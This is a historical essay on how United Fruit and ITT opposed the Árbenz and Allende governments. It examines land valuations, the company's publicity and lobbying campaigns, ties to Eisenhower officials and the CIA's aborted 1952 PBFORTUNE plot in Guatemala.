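# Corporations as participants in coups: United Fruit in Guatemala and ITT in Chile

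## What were the two companies, and what did they stand to lose?

The United Fruit Company was a Boston firm that grew bananas in Central and South America and shipped them north. The International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation (ITT) was a New York conglomerate with telephone companies, factories and hotels in many countries. Each had a large business in a Latin American country whose elected government set out to take over part of that business, and each worked against that government while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly did the same. President Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala resigned on 27 June 1954, nine days after exiles armed by the CIA crossed the border. The Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973. Historians still disagree about how large a part the companies played in either event.

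In a coup, a small group illegally seizes a country's executive power, usually with the help of part of the armed forces. A state's security apparatus is its intelligence services, its armed forces and the officials who direct them. Expropriation is a state's taking of private property, with or without compensation. Governments often expropriate lawfully, so disputes tend to be about how much they should pay.

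Covert action is a secret operation meant to change events abroad while hiding the sponsoring government's role. Spying aims to collect information, though the line between the two can be thin. *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975) gives the example of a foreign political party. If the CIA pays the party to help it win votes, that is covert action, but paying someone inside the party for information is intelligence collection. The report was written by staff of the Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated the American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Major covert actions were supposed to get approval from a small White House body, called the Special Group until 1964, then the 303 Committee, and from 1969 the 40 Committee. The president's national security adviser chaired it, and senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA sat on it. A president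 could bypass it, as Richard Nixon did over Chile in 1970.

### United Fruit in Guatemala

United Fruit was the largest private enterprise in Guatemala, with banana plantations at Tiquisate on the Pacific side and at Bananera on the Atlantic. Its power in the country came as much from transport as from land. *The United Fruit Company in Latin America* (May and Plaza, 1958) gives the fullest account of how it gained that power. The company opened its books for the study, which is favorable to it.

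In the early 1930s a contract obliged United Fruit to build a port on Guatemala's Pacific coast. The country's main railway, the International Railways of Central America, earned much of its income by hauling coffee and other goods from the Pacific side across the mountains to Puerto Barrios on the Atlantic. The railway was nearly bankrupt, and a Pacific port would have put it out of business. So in 1936 United Fruit invested $2.6 million in the railway and received 42.6 percent of its shares. The government released the company from its obligation to build the port, and bananas from Tiquisate, on the Pacific side, went 300 miles by rail to Puerto Barrios.

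The company paid the railway $60 for each car of bananas, while its competitors paid $130. May and Plaza think the company's own work in assembling trains, and the low rent it charged for its rolling stock, justified part of the gap. Guillermo Toriello, Guatemala's ambassador in Washington, said the railway charged United Fruit $75 a car and Guatemalans $575, according to the State Department desk officer's account in Fisher's *Memorandum of Conversation* (March 1953). Toriello said this was why his government had to build a highway to the Atlantic. Even Life's *The Red Outpost in Central America* (1953), which was hostile to the Árbenz government, reported that many Guatemalans hated the company for controlling the railway and the Puerto Barrios waterfront.

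The popular account overstates United Fruit's share of Guatemala's land. Jacobin's *Chiquita Must Pay for Its Crimes in Latin America* (2024) repeats the common claim that it was more than 40 percent. May and Plaza put it at less than 2 percent in 1955. They were close to the company, but sources from before the coup give a similar figure. Time magazine gave the Tiquisate property as 300,000 acres. For the Atlantic side, the American ambassador's figures in Schoenfeld's *Telegram From the Embassy in Guatemala to the Department of State* of August 1953 add up to 263,000 acres. Together that is 563,000 acres in a country of about 27 million, or roughly 2 percent.

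A milder version of the claim, that the company owned about 42 percent of the *arable* land, is also wrong. It would mean Guatemala had only about 1.3 million arable acres, less than the land reform redistributed. The error may have started with a true figure. United Fruit owned 42.6 percent of the railway, and the first expropriation took about 40 percent of the company's Guatemalan land, according to a student page at UMBC, a university in Maryland.

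Most of the company's land lay idle. The company held it in reserve mainly because of Panama disease, a soil fungus that kills banana plants. A farm at Tiquisate lasted about ten years before the fungus forced the company off it, and the company had enough reserve land there to keep moving for another 30 to 40 years. According to a second UMBC page, the company also wanted to keep competitors from using the land. May and Plaza defend the reserves but concede that the company owned far more land than it needed across the six countries they studied. They say it often had to buy large tracts whole to get the good parts.

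### The revolution of 1944 and Decree 900

A revolution in 1944 ended the dictatorship of General Jorge Ubico and brought in elected governments, a social security system and legal trade unions. In 1950, State Department officials called the programme "at its outset commendable". They also noted that the new Labor Code had brought the government into direct conflict with United Fruit, the country's largest employer.

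Árbenz, an army officer who won the presidency in 1950, went further. About 2 percent of the population controlled 72 percent of the arable land, and much of it went unfarmed. Decree 900, the land reform law of June 1952, let the state take idle land on large estates and give it to peasants. The state could take any uncultivated land on estates above 672 acres, but on estates of 224 to 672 acres it could do so only if the owner farmed less than two thirds. Landless people applied to a local committee, which ruled on the claim. Owners could appeal as far as the president, but not to the courts. When the Supreme Court ruled for a landholder anyway, Congress removed four justices. The state paid owners in government bonds, based on the value they themselves had declared for tax.

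According to the reference publisher EBSCO, some 100,000 families received 1.5 million acres in about eighteen months. The owners got a little over $8 million for the land, an average of between five and six dollars an acre.

In February 1953 the Guatemalan government announced that it would take most of United Fruit's Tiquisate reserve. Time reported that Guatemala offered $594,572 for the 233,973 acres, in 25-year bonds at 3 percent, which would have paid less than $18,000 a year in interest. The company unofficially valued the land at $11.5 million at that point. When the American government formally presented the claim in 1954, Time reported that it had risen to $15,854,849, almost 27 times the offer.

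| Valuation of the Tiquisate land | Total | Per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Company's purchase price, about twenty years earlier | about $346,000 | $1.48 |
| Guatemala's offer, 1953 | $594,572 | $2.54 |
| Company's unofficial valuation, 1953 | $11.5 million | about $49 |
| American government's claim, 1954 | $15,854,849 | about $68 |

The purchase price per acre is from EBSCO, which puts the offer at $2.99 an acre and the claim at $75. Those figures imply a smaller area, around 210,000 acres, so they are probably based on a different count of the land.

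Guatemala argued that the company had set the tax value itself and had paid tax on it for years, so it could hardly complain when the state bought at that price. Toriello, who had lost land of his own under the decree, told the State Department that the declared value was fair payment. The United States replied with a rule that Secretary of State Cordell Hull had laid down when Mexico seized foreign oil companies in 1938, that a government may expropriate property but must pay "adequate, effective and prompt" compensation. On that view, a low tax declaration, which the authorities had accepted for years, did not fix what the land was worth, and long-term bonds were not prompt payment. Eisenhower (1963), in *Mandate for Change*, his memoir of his first term as president, called the bonds "woefully inadequate".

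Neither figure looks much like a market price. Owners everywhere declare low values for tax, and $2.54 an acre was surely low. But Time described the Tiquisate land, which it put at a slightly smaller 225,000 acres, as 125,000 acres of woods and brush, 87,000 leased out for cattle and crops, and 12,000 lent to workers to grow food. May and Plaza write that there was very little demand for such land unless it suited bananas, and that the company would have sold its surplus for a nominal price. The claim of $68 an acre makes sense mainly as the reserve's value to United Fruit, which needed new land to plant when the fungus came.

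Losing its reserve land was the main threat to United Fruit's business. The decree exempted planted land, so the company could go on exporting, but without reserves it would have had to shrink year by year. In August 1953 a second order took 174,000 acres on the Atlantic side, mostly forest and abandoned banana land. The company's acting manager told the embassy that the 89,000 acres left there were too rugged or too scattered for large-scale growing.

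Eisenhower also called the seizure discriminatory because, he said, two thirds of all the land expropriated belonged to United Fruit. This could only have been true early in the reform, because the two orders covered about 408,000 acres, a little over a quarter of the land eventually redistributed.

### ITT in Chile

ITT's stake in Chile was larger in dollars than United Fruit's in Guatemala, and easier to value. The main contemporary account is *ITT in Chile*, published in April 1972 by the North American Congress on Latin America, a research group hostile to the company. ITT had six Chilean affiliates, which employed about 8,000 workers and were worth around $200 million. Among foreign investors, only the copper companies Anaconda and Kennecott had more. ITT's most valuable holding was a 70 percent share of the Chilean Telephone Company, which had sales of $60 million in 1968 and a government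 guarantee of at least 10 percent profit a year.

Salvador Allende, a Marxist and member of the Socialist Party, ran for president for the fourth time in 1970. His platform had barely changed over the years. The Church Committee summarises it as redistributing income, nationalising the major industries beginning with copper, greatly expanding land reform, and building closer relations with socialist and communist countries. In 1958 he lost to the conservative Jorge Alessandri by less than three percentage points, while a leftist priest took 3.3 percent. In 1964 the Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei, backed by some $3 million of secret CIA spending, beat him easily with 57 percent of the vote.

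On 4 September 1970 Allende came first with a little over 36 percent of the vote. Alessandri, running again, had about 35, and the Christian Democrat Radomiro Tomic about 28. Under the Chilean constitution, when no candidate had a majority, Congress chose between the top two. By custom it picked the front-runner, as it had with Alessandri in 1958, but the law did not require it to. Congress was due to vote on 24 October, so anyone who wanted to stop Allende had seven weeks to try to influence its members or the army. ITT offered the CIA money during this period. Congress still confirmed Allende, and he took office on 3 November.

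How much ITT stood to lose depended on the terms of a takeover. Peru, Ecuador and Brazil had recently nationalised ITT telephone companies, on terms that were very favourable to ITT according to *ITT in Chile*, so ITT had some reason to expect payment. In the talks that followed, though, ITT valued its Chilean telephone company at $153 million and the government valued it at $24 million. ITT's figure was about six times the government's, a smaller ratio than in Guatemala, but the difference in dollars was far larger. On 30 September 1971, with no agreement, the government took over the running of the telephone company on the ground that its service was "highly deficient".

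### How a firm can take part in a coup

Both companies, then, had a strong motive. A motive does not tell us what they did, and writers on these cases often use "involved" or "behind" for very different things. Jacobin lists United Fruit beside the CIA and the Guatemalan military among those who overthrew Árbenz. The reporter George Gedda, in The Foreign Service Journal (2004), finds no proof that the company had any role in organising or executing the coup. To see what they disagree about, it helps to separate the things a firm might do. From least to most direct:

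1. Lobbying. The firm asks its own government to act against the foreign one, often through lawyers or former officials with friends in office.
2. Publicity. It pays to change what journalists, legislators and voters believe about the foreign government.
3. Information. Its staff on the spot tell the security apparatus what they see and hear, for instance which officers are unhappy or what a ship has unloaded.
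4. Money. It funds opposition parties, newspapers or the plotters themselves, perhaps by way of an intelligence service.
5. Cover and transport. It lends its ships, trains, offices or job titles so that agents and weapons can move without attracting notice.
6. Proposing the operation. It brings officials a plan to remove the government, or presses them to adopt one.
7. Carrying it out. People in the firm's pay recruit, arm or command the force that seizes power.

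The list is ordered by how close each activity is to the coup itself, which is a poor guide to its effect. A proposal may never be acted on, while a press campaign may change what a president thinks he can get away with. The evidence also gets thinner further down the list. Lobbying and publicity leave letters, invoices and newspaper articles, but a favour to an intelligence service may leave no record outside a classified file.

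### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1936 | United Fruit raises its share of Guatemala's main railway to 42.6 percent |
| 1944 | Revolution ends the Ubico dictatorship in Guatemala |
| 1950 | Árbenz wins the presidency |
| June 1952 | Guatemala adopts Decree 900 |
| October 1952 | The State Department stops PBFORTUNE, a CIA plan to arm Guatemalan exiles |
| February 1953 | Guatemala announces the expropriation at Tiquisate |
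| August 1953 | Second expropriation order, at Bananera; President Eisenhower approves PBSUCCESS, the CIA operation against Árbenz |
| 18 June 1954 | Exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas enter Guatemala from Honduras |
| 27 June 1954 | Árbenz resigns; Castillo Armas takes power within weeks |
| 4 September 1970 | Allende finishes first in Chile's presidential election, without a majority |
| 24 October 1970 | The Chilean Congress chooses Allende |
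| 30 September 1971 | Chile takes over the running of ITT's telephone company |
| March 1972 | The columnist Jack Anderson publishes ITT's internal memos on Chile |
| 11 September 1973 | The Chilean armed forces overthrow Allende |
| 1975 | The Church Committee publishes its staff report on Chile |

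## How did United Fruit turn Washington against the Guatemalan government?

United Fruit began by asking the American embassy for help. Guatemala's 1947 labor code let workers on large estates organize, and strikes followed at both of the company's plantations. According to Cullather (1994), who wrote the CIA's classified history of the coup, the company had never needed official support before, but now it wanted American diplomats to negotiate for it. The embassy agreed, and its first secretary explained that rough treatment of a Guatemalan company was Guatemala's affair, but "if they handle an American company roughly it is our business".

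Embassy pressure did not get United Fruit what it wanted, so the company hired lobbyists and publicists to take its case to Congress, the administration and the newspapers. They argued that attacks on the company were a sign of communism. Its public relations director told audiences that they could substitute "United States" for "United Fruit" wherever it appeared in Communist propaganda.

### Edward Bernays and the press

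The best known of these publicists was Edward Bernays, who had helped persuade American women to smoke. Samuel Zemurray, who ran United Fruit, hired him in the early 1940s, at first mainly to sell more bananas. *Watch Out for the Top Banana* (Tye 2006) reconstructs his work from fifty-three boxes of papers that the Library of Congress opened after Bernays died in 1995. Bernays gives his own version in his 1965 memoir, *Biography of an Idea*. Both accounts focus on Bernays, so they may overstate his importance.

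Bernays first set up a Middle America Information Bureau in his own office. It sent articles to newspapers and corresponded with 25,000 people he considered opinion leaders. Tye calls it a front group, although Bernays writes that its full title included the words "conducted by the United Fruit Company". Samuel Rovner, who joined Bernays in 1943 and wrote many of the articles, recalled that he knew little about Latin America and got most of his material from the company.

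In 1947 Bernays spent a month in Honduras and Guatemala as the company's guest. He came back with a long list of criticisms, including that the company treated its local workers as machines and had brought in too many Southerners with racial prejudices. Nobody answered his report. He also warned Zemurray that revolution would spread through the region, and Zemurray replied that the Indians were too ignorant and had no press or radio to spread it.

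By 1950 Bernays had press coverage to build on. The New York Herald Tribune sent Fitzhugh Turner to the region that January, and he found Communist sympathisers in important press, radio and government posts, though he thought Guatemalan leftism was Latin and not Russian. On 18 March The Nation, a liberal weekly, carried a similar article. Bernays proposed mailing it to 100,000 liberals, whose opinion he thought would be decisive, and Zemurray agreed. Tye found one plan in which Bernays proposed that ten mass-circulation magazines, including Reader's Digest and the Saturday Evening Post, each run a slightly different story. The company would hire a suitable writer for any magazine that wanted its article supplied. That autumn Bernays pressed for coverage in many publications at once, but the company took three weeks to reply that it would hold off for now.

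Events in Iran seem to have changed the company's mind. In spring 1951 Bernays read that the Iranian government had expropriated the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, and he telephoned Edmund Whitman, United Fruit's publicity chief, to say that Guatemala might do the same. In late April, with Zemurray's approval, he went to see Arthur Hays Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times. Bernays had earlier helped to organise a lunch, sponsored by Sulzberger and his wife, for a doctor who treated celiac disease with a banana diet. Sulzberger had also visited Guatemala and seen an anti-American demonstration there. On 15 May he wrote to Bernays that coverage was under way, and the paper's correspondent Crede Calhoun produced a series of articles. By mid-July Time, Newsweek, U.S. News and World Report and the Atlantic were all covering Guatemala. Bernays was sure that Calhoun's articles had prompted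 this coverage, but he had an obvious interest in believing it.

In January 1952 Bernays organized a two-week tour of the region for eleven editors, publishers and correspondents, as guests of the company. They came from Time, Newsweek, the United Press, the Scripps-Howard newspapers, the Christian Science Monitor and five city papers. Whitman, the company's publicity chief, travelled with them as host. Bernays insisted that they could go anywhere and talk to anyone. Thomas McCann, a former company publicist, wrote in his memoir that the company had "carefully staged and regulated" what they saw. McCann joined the company only that year, so he may not have seen the planning. But even by Bernays's account, the company chose the guests, paid for the trip and sent Whitman along.

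The stories that followed were what the company wanted. Ludwell Denny, the foreign editor of Scripps-Howard, wrote of efforts in Guatemala to stir up hatred of "Yankee monopoly capital". In February John McCormack and Joseph Martin, two congressmen from the company's home state of Massachusetts, made speeches about Guatemala, and the Boston Chamber of Commerce cited the speeches when it expressed alarm in a telegram to the secretary of state.

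A month later Guatemala unexpectedly offered United Fruit the labor contract it had been seeking. The company took this as a victory, but Bernays told its president, Kenneth Redmond, that the Communists had made only a tactical retreat, and urged him to keep "pointing the finger at Communism in Guatemala". This is the clearest sign in Bernays's papers that a wage settlement would no longer have ended the campaign, even though a labor dispute had started it. Decree 900 did not threaten the company's land until three months later.

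Over the next two years Bernays acted more and more like a private intelligence officer. He proposed psychological profiles of Árbenz and his colleagues and an investigator to survey Guatemalan politics, and he helped set up a network of informants in Central America. He passed the more sensitive material to a "confidential list" of about 100 writers. In May 1954 he told an editor at the International News Service that the Soviet embassy in Mexico City was funnelling weapons to Guatemala, attributing part of this to a correspondent in Guatemala City and the rest to a "gentleman in Honduras". He also commissioned a newspaperman in Vienna to report on a school in Prague that trained Latin American Communists. He gave the story to the foreign editor of the New York Times, which ran an article about a "school for Red agents" on 7 October 1953.

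McCann estimated that the company paid Bernays more than $100,000 a year for his advice alone. The campaign also had help the company did not pay for. In January 1954 Senator Alexander Wiley, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, accused the Communists of trying to make Guatemala a beachhead, and the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, sent out 300,000 copies of his speech. Bernays reports this without claiming any part in it. By June, shortly before the invasion, news agencies and major papers were calling him constantly to ask what he had heard.

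### Clements, Braden and Corcoran

Bernays was one of several people United Fruit hired, and he did not know about all of them. Another was John Clements, whom Tye describes as a powerful conservative. Clements wrote and circulated a report on Guatemala, so officials and editors could hear the company's case from a conservative as well as from Bernays's liberal contacts.

United Fruit hired Spruille Braden, who had been ambassador to Argentina and then, from 1945 to 1947, the State Department's chief official for Latin America. Bernays, who had no dealings with him on Guatemala, thought the company had engaged him "as a front lawyer" and that he had a phobia about communism. In a speech at Dartmouth in March 1953, Braden charged that Nicaragua had once expelled a Guatemalan diplomat, Mr. Chocano, for carrying Communist propaganda. Chocano was by then second to Guillermo Toriello at the Guatemalan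 embassy in Washington. Toriello took a copy of the speech to John Moors Cabot, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, and told him the charge was utterly false. He also complained of an article in the American Mercury and of a newspaper for schoolchildren that made his country look Communist. In Fisher's record of the meeting, Cabot answered that Braden was not in the government and spoke only for himself, and neither man mentioned Braden's work for United Fruit.

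Two weeks later, on 9 April, Guatemala's foreign minister did raise it in a letter to the United Nations. He wrote that the American press was running a systematic campaign against his country, and he called Braden the head of United Fruit's public relations department. That was Whitman's job, but the minister was right that the company was paying Braden.

Thomas Corcoran, a lawyer from Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal inner circle, worked out of public view and had friends throughout the government. Cullather quotes him advising the company that its problem was "not with bananas" and that it had to deal with its political problem. In May 1950 he asked Thomas Mann, who ran the State Department's Central American office, how they might get a centrist elected president of Guatemala. Mann thought no special action was necessary. He and his colleagues expected Árbenz to win and regarded him as an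 opportunist who would steer a middle course, because his country depended on American trade and arms.

Cullather writes that Corcoran then went to see Allen Dulles, the CIA's deputy director, on 9 May, but that the agency showed little interest without the State Department's approval. Either the title or the year must be wrong, because Dulles took his first full-time post at the CIA in January 1951. Corcoran approached the agency again in 1952.

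It is hard to tell how much else Corcoran did. The State Department's published volume on the Guatemala operation has more than 280 documents, and the index lists him in only four. But lobbyists do much of their work by telephone or over lunch, so that count may understate his role. CIA censors also cut part of what Cullather wrote about him.

### Personal and financial ties

Critics of the coup have long pointed to links between United Fruit and the men who ran Eisenhower's foreign policy. Several of these links are real, but the most damaging ones have the least evidence.

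John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had been a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm that worked for United Fruit. His brother Allen, who headed the CIA from 1953, had practised at the same firm. On 24 May 1954 Toriello, by then foreign minister, told the American ambassador, John Peurifoy, that this connection left him with no confidence in John Foster Dulles's impartiality. Peurifoy's telegram reporting the conversation is in a collection of documents on the company at the College of Wooster in Ohio. Some writers also say that John Foster Dulles personally helped arrange the deal that gave the company control of Guatemala's railway. That is plausible for a lawyer in his position, but the secondary works that repeat it seldom cite a contract or letter.

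Many accounts claim that both Dulles brothers owned United Fruit shares. Gedda, in The Foreign Service Journal, states this as fact without a source. It could be true, since United Fruit was one of the country's largest companies and many wealthy lawyers must have held its stock. But the claim is hearsay until someone produces a share register, a tax return or a disclosure form that proves it.

The claim that Allen Dulles sat on the company's board while he ran the CIA has even weaker support. An essay in the College of Wooster collection repeats it, citing a reference guide to wars. Large companies publish the names of their directors, so his seat would have been hard to hide and would be easy to document today.

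Records show how the Dulles brothers handled at least one question that mattered to United Fruit while they were in office. The Justice Department wanted to bring an antitrust suit against the company, and the National Security Council discussed it on 17 June 1954, the day before the invasion. According to the memorandum in the College of Wooster collection, John Foster Dulles saw no reason to wait. He thought a suit might even be "positively advantageous", because many Central Americans believed that American policy existed to protect the fruit company. Allen Dulles preferred to wait a month, until the situation in Guatemala "would have been clarified". The brothers would probably not have talked this way if they had been protecting their own shares, though neither proposed leaving Árbenz in power.

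Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, came from the Old Colony Trust Company, a Boston bank with connections to United Fruit. At the same meeting, he asked the council to excuse him from the discussion because of those connections, so both the tie and his recognition of a conflict of interest are certain. He stepped aside only from the lawsuit, and the memorandum does not show him leaving when the council discussed Guatemala itself.

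The Cabots are the best documented of the family ties. John Moors Cabot, the official who heard Toriello's complaint about Braden, was the brother of Thomas Cabot, who had briefly been president of United Fruit. Bernays remembered Thomas mainly for shutting down the Middle America Information Bureau as soon as he took over, after it had put out a story about a four-eyed fish. Redmond was president by March 1952. At a White House meeting in January 1954, John Cabot thought Guatemala's ambassador had accused him of owning United Fruit shares, and he told Eisenhower that this was untrue. The record of the exchange, also at the College of Wooster, is Cabot's own, so it proves only that he made the denial.

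Popular accounts often describe Henry Cabot Lodge, a senator from Massachusetts until 1953 and then ambassador to the United Nations, as a major United Fruit stockholder. The Wooster essay takes this claim from *Bitter Fruit*, a 1982 history of the coup by the journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer. Lodge's finances are less clear than his part in the events. When Guatemala appealed to the Security Council in June 1954, he warned the Soviet Union to stay out of the hemisphere, though any ambassador of Eisenhower's would have had to say much the same.

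Walter Bedell Smith ran the CIA until early 1953, became under secretary of state, and joined United Fruit's board after he left the government. Because he joined the board after the coup, the appointment does not by itself show why he acted as he did before it, though it looks bad and it is reasonable to ask whether he expected it. The evidence about his views is mixed. Cullather reports that in early 1952 Smith asked a subordinate whether Guatemalan dissidents could overthrow Árbenz with help from neighbouring dictators. Bernays heard in May 1954 that Smith disagreed with Dulles and wanted to wait and see.

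Another link was Edmund Whitman's wife, Ann, who became Eisenhower's personal secretary. The Whitmans had travelled with the Bernays family on the 1947 tour. Bernays mentions this in passing and does not suggest that Ann ever carried a message.

### What the campaign added

American officials were worried about Guatemalan communists before Bernays's campaign was under way. The FBI opened files on two of them in 1946 but found little of interest. According to Cullather, officials' concern grew in 1948 and 1949 with the Berlin crisis, the Communist victory in China and the first Soviet atomic bomb. They looked again at Guatemala and saw Communists in influential posts in the unions and the ruling party. The State Department gave President Juan José Arévalo, Árbenz's predecessor, the names of people it wanted out of high positions, and he refused to remove them. In August 1950 the CIA's covert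 action office wrote of "the rapid growth of Communist activity" in Guatemala. Cullather dates Corcoran's visit to Dulles to three months earlier but does not connect the two. The resulting CIA project had a budget of just $6,000.

Officials did not simply adopt the company's view of Guatemala either. The CIA's intelligence estimate for 1952 called the company's conflict with the government a natural consequence of the 1944 revolution and said the Communists had made the conflict worse for their own purposes. The analysts thought Árbenz would gain strength if the company gave in, and that its withdrawal would probably not bring down the government that year. American aid officials considered Decree 900 a moderate law. The College of Wooster's *Information Report* shows that in October 1952 a CIA source traced Árbenz's ideas to Roosevelt's New Deal rather than to Moscow. If the company had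 controlled what Washington knew about Guatemala, it would have blocked these judgments. By May 1953 State Department officials sounded much more fearful, but according to his memo in the College of Wooster collection, the official in charge of Central America based his alarm on what he had heard about a huge May Day parade and a threatening speech by a Communist labor leader.

The Guatemalan government did not always blame the company. In December 1952, Toriello hinted to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that wild stories from the Guatemalan opposition had misled the Americans, according to the State Department's *Guatemala, 1952–1954*. Landowners and exiles had as much reason as United Fruit to call Árbenz a Communist, and some of them had better access to American diplomats in Guatemala.

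United Fruit did make Guatemala harder for officials to ignore. In 1950 the State Department's Latin American bureau had already settled its policy, but it took the matter to the under secretary because of "unusual interest expressed on the Hill and elsewhere", according to *Memorandum by the Director of the Executive Secretariat (McWilliams)*. The memo does not identify who had stirred up this interest in Congress and elsewhere, but United Fruit was already lobbying. If the company was behind it, its lobbying brought the subject to a more senior official without changing the bureau's views.

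U.S. officials judged Arévalo's nationalism partly by how he treated American firms, United Fruit above all. They therefore saw each strike or tax demand both as a commercial dispute and as a sign of which way the country was going. The embassy already thought this way before Bernays began working hard to encourage it.

The company had its best chance of making a difference by influencing public opinion, but its effect there is the hardest to measure. McCann saw "a complete turnaround in the reportage" and credited Bernays, but both men were publicists with a professional interest in believing that publicity works. The land seizures of 1953 and the Soviet-bloc arms shipment that reached Guatemala in May 1954 would have made headlines without any help. The press was also never unanimous. Sidney Gruson and Herbert Matthews of the New York Times did not believe that Guatemala was going Communist,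 and Bernays admits that in January 1954 three well-informed correspondents gave him three different opinions. He also thought that Americans in 1952 cared more about Communists in France and Italy than about those in Guatemala. Liberal papers, which he had tried hardest to win over, criticised the intervention afterwards.

The campaign mostly amplified a fear that U.S. officials already had. It probably made intervention politically easier, because by 1954 newspaper readers were familiar with the idea of a Communist Guatemala and few politicians wanted to defend Árbenz. The CIA could run a secret operation without a vote in Congress, but it needed the press and Congress not to ask too many questions when the planes appeared.

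By then United Fruit was making it harder for Washington to rally Latin American governments behind the policy the company had asked for. They saw the company as a symbol of American imperialism, and many sympathised with Guatemala's treatment of it. In his telegram of 24 May Peurifoy advised the State Department to "play down fruit company problem for present and concentrate on Commie issue". The Wooster editors read this as an attempt to hide an economic motive, but Peurifoy himself gave a tactical reason. He thought the Guatemalans wanted to draw out talks about the company until the moment for action against them had passed.

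## Did United Fruit take part in the operations of 1952 and 1954?

United Fruit's lobbyist helped launch the CIA's first attempt to overthrow Árbenz, which the State Department stopped in October 1952. The evidence that the company took part in the successful 1954 operation is much weaker.

### PBFORTUNE

The best evidence for 1952 is the State Department's *Report* of 8 October 1952, a short chronology that someone at the CIA drew up on the day the operation, code-named PBFORTUNE, collapsed. It begins some time before 12 March, when Thomas Corcoran, United Fruit's lobbyist, and a second person, whose name is still secret, approached the CIA's director, Walter Bedell Smith, through its inspector general, Stuart Hedden. They asked Smith to help the "Castillo Armas and Cordova Cerna movement".

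Carlos Castillo Armas was a former Guatemalan colonel who had trained at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. In November 1950 he led a failed attack on an army base, went to prison, and escaped the following June. Juan Córdova Cerna was the movement's leading civilian. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952-1954. Guatemala* (2003), the volume that contains the chronology, identifies him as a "lawyer for United Fruit Company in Guatemala". So the company's Washington lobbyist was asking the CIA to help a revolt led in part by its Guatemalan lawyer.

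| Date in 1952 | Entry in the CIA chronology |
|---|---|
| Before 12 March | Corcoran and another person ask Smith for help |
| 12–14 March | CIA officers meet contacts in New Orleans and Mexico; E. Howard Hunt, later one of the Watergate conspirators, joins the project |
| May | The agency receives the rebels' plan, and a General Edson reviews it; an officer goes to Honduras to advise Castillo Armas |
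| 14 July | Decision to supply arms and equipment |
| 24 July | An officer goes to Raritan to arrange the arms and their packing |
| 12 August | Smith confirms, through Hedden, that the rebels will get the arms |
| 9 September | Smith approves recommendations to aid Castillo Armas |
| 4 October | Smith gives the order "to get the show on the road" |
| 8 October | "State stops the show" |

Corcoran had other clients, and the chronology does not name the one he was acting for, but other papers strongly suggest it was United Fruit. In January 1952 J.C. King, who ran the CIA's Western Hemisphere Division, passed on a report that the company had offered Castillo Armas aid. The State Department volume, following Cullather, says that the rebels had money from Nicaragua, the Dominican Republic and United Fruit. In March the CIA arranged to get information about both sides' forces from Castillo Armas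 through a man based at La Lima, a United Fruit town in Honduras. CIA censors removed the man's name and that of his workplace.

At this point the company's quarrel with the government was still mainly about labor. After storms wrecked its main Guatemalan plantation in September 1951, the company had suspended about 4,000 of the 7,000 workers there. A labor court ordered it to take them back with pay. The company refused, and the court attached some of its property to cover the wages.

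Corcoran may not have given the CIA the idea. A draft history that the agency wrote in September 1953 dates the first of its many meetings on Guatemala to November 1951, with people whose names remain secret. On 22 January 1952 headquarters asked one of its stations to find Castillo Armas but not to contact him. Four days later it asked for a list of the leading Communists whom a new government would wish to "eliminate immediately". The agency was thus following the plot before March. Corcoran or someone else from the company may have been at those earlier meetings, but it is just as possible that he was urging the agency to do something it was already willing to do.

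Corcoran was still in touch with Hedden in April, when he told him that he had tried to persuade a Catholic official, Monsignor Carroll, to send Guatemala the American missionaries who had been recalled from China. Corcoran argued that communism was the Church's one major enemy and that the danger was far greater in Latin America than in the United States. Carroll replied that he needed the men at home.

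### Who was to pay, and whose ship was it?

On 15 July, the day after the decision to supply arms, Hedden and Allen Dulles, then the CIA's deputy director, met a man whom Hedden's memo identifies only as "T". They told him that they "looked with favor upon a change of management", but that his clients should pay for it because "the clients' interests were materially involved". The agency had no leaders or fighters to offer. It could tell the clients where to buy arms, or persuade friends to hand some over if the clients promised to repay them "when the business became established". T replied that legal obstacles made it very hard for his clients to provide money in advance, and asked whether the CIA would lend it to them. Dulles and Hedden postponed answering. T then arranged to bring his clients to New York to meet the head of another group that already had cash.

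T could well be Corcoran, who was known as Tommy and whose client fits the description. But the volume's editors do not identify T, and their index does not list Corcoran for this memo. Whoever T was, the conversation shows that in 1952 the CIA expected businesses that stood to gain from a coup to pay for it. A week later a CIA official told three others, apparently from the State Department, that the rebels might need no government cash because "certain rich parties" had joined the effort.

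It is unclear how much the rich parties gave. A CIA officer estimated on 9 July that the rebels needed $225,000. By September, someone whose name is still secret had raised $38,000. None of the PBFORTUNE papers in the volume records a payment by United Fruit.

Popular accounts often say that a United Fruit freighter was to carry the arms. The papers are consistent with this but do not prove it. The officer who made the July estimate recommended that "the other parties interested in the operation" arrange air transport and ocean shipping. On the night of 8 October, King met several people whose initials are secret to discuss the arms, which they called "machinery". One of them said he could re-route his ship, which was due in New Orleans on Monday, to a place the CIA controlled. United Fruit is the obvious candidate because it had a large merchant fleet and a material interest in the outcome,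 but another shipping company could have supplied the ship.

### Why the State Department stopped it

The CIA thought it had the State Department's permission. On 10 July Dulles, Hedden and two colleagues asked Edward Miller, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, and his deputy Thomas Mann whether the department would like a different government in Guatemala, whether it would oppose one that came to power by force, and whether it wanted the CIA to bring about the change. According to one of the CIA men, the answers were yes, no, and a vague reply that seemed to mean yes. Smith was not satisfied and telephoned David Bruce, the under secretary of state. Dulles later told his staff that they had the "green light", but Bruce could not remember saying anything that amounted to approval.

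The Nicaraguans then exposed the operation. Their dictator, Anastasio Somoza, had told President Truman's aides that he and Castillo Armas could deal with Guatemala if they had the weapons. His son asked Miller at a gathering in Panama where the "machinery" was, and the Nicaraguan and Dominican ambassadors raised the matter with Mann. The arms had already left the warehouse for New Orleans when the State Department refused an export license.

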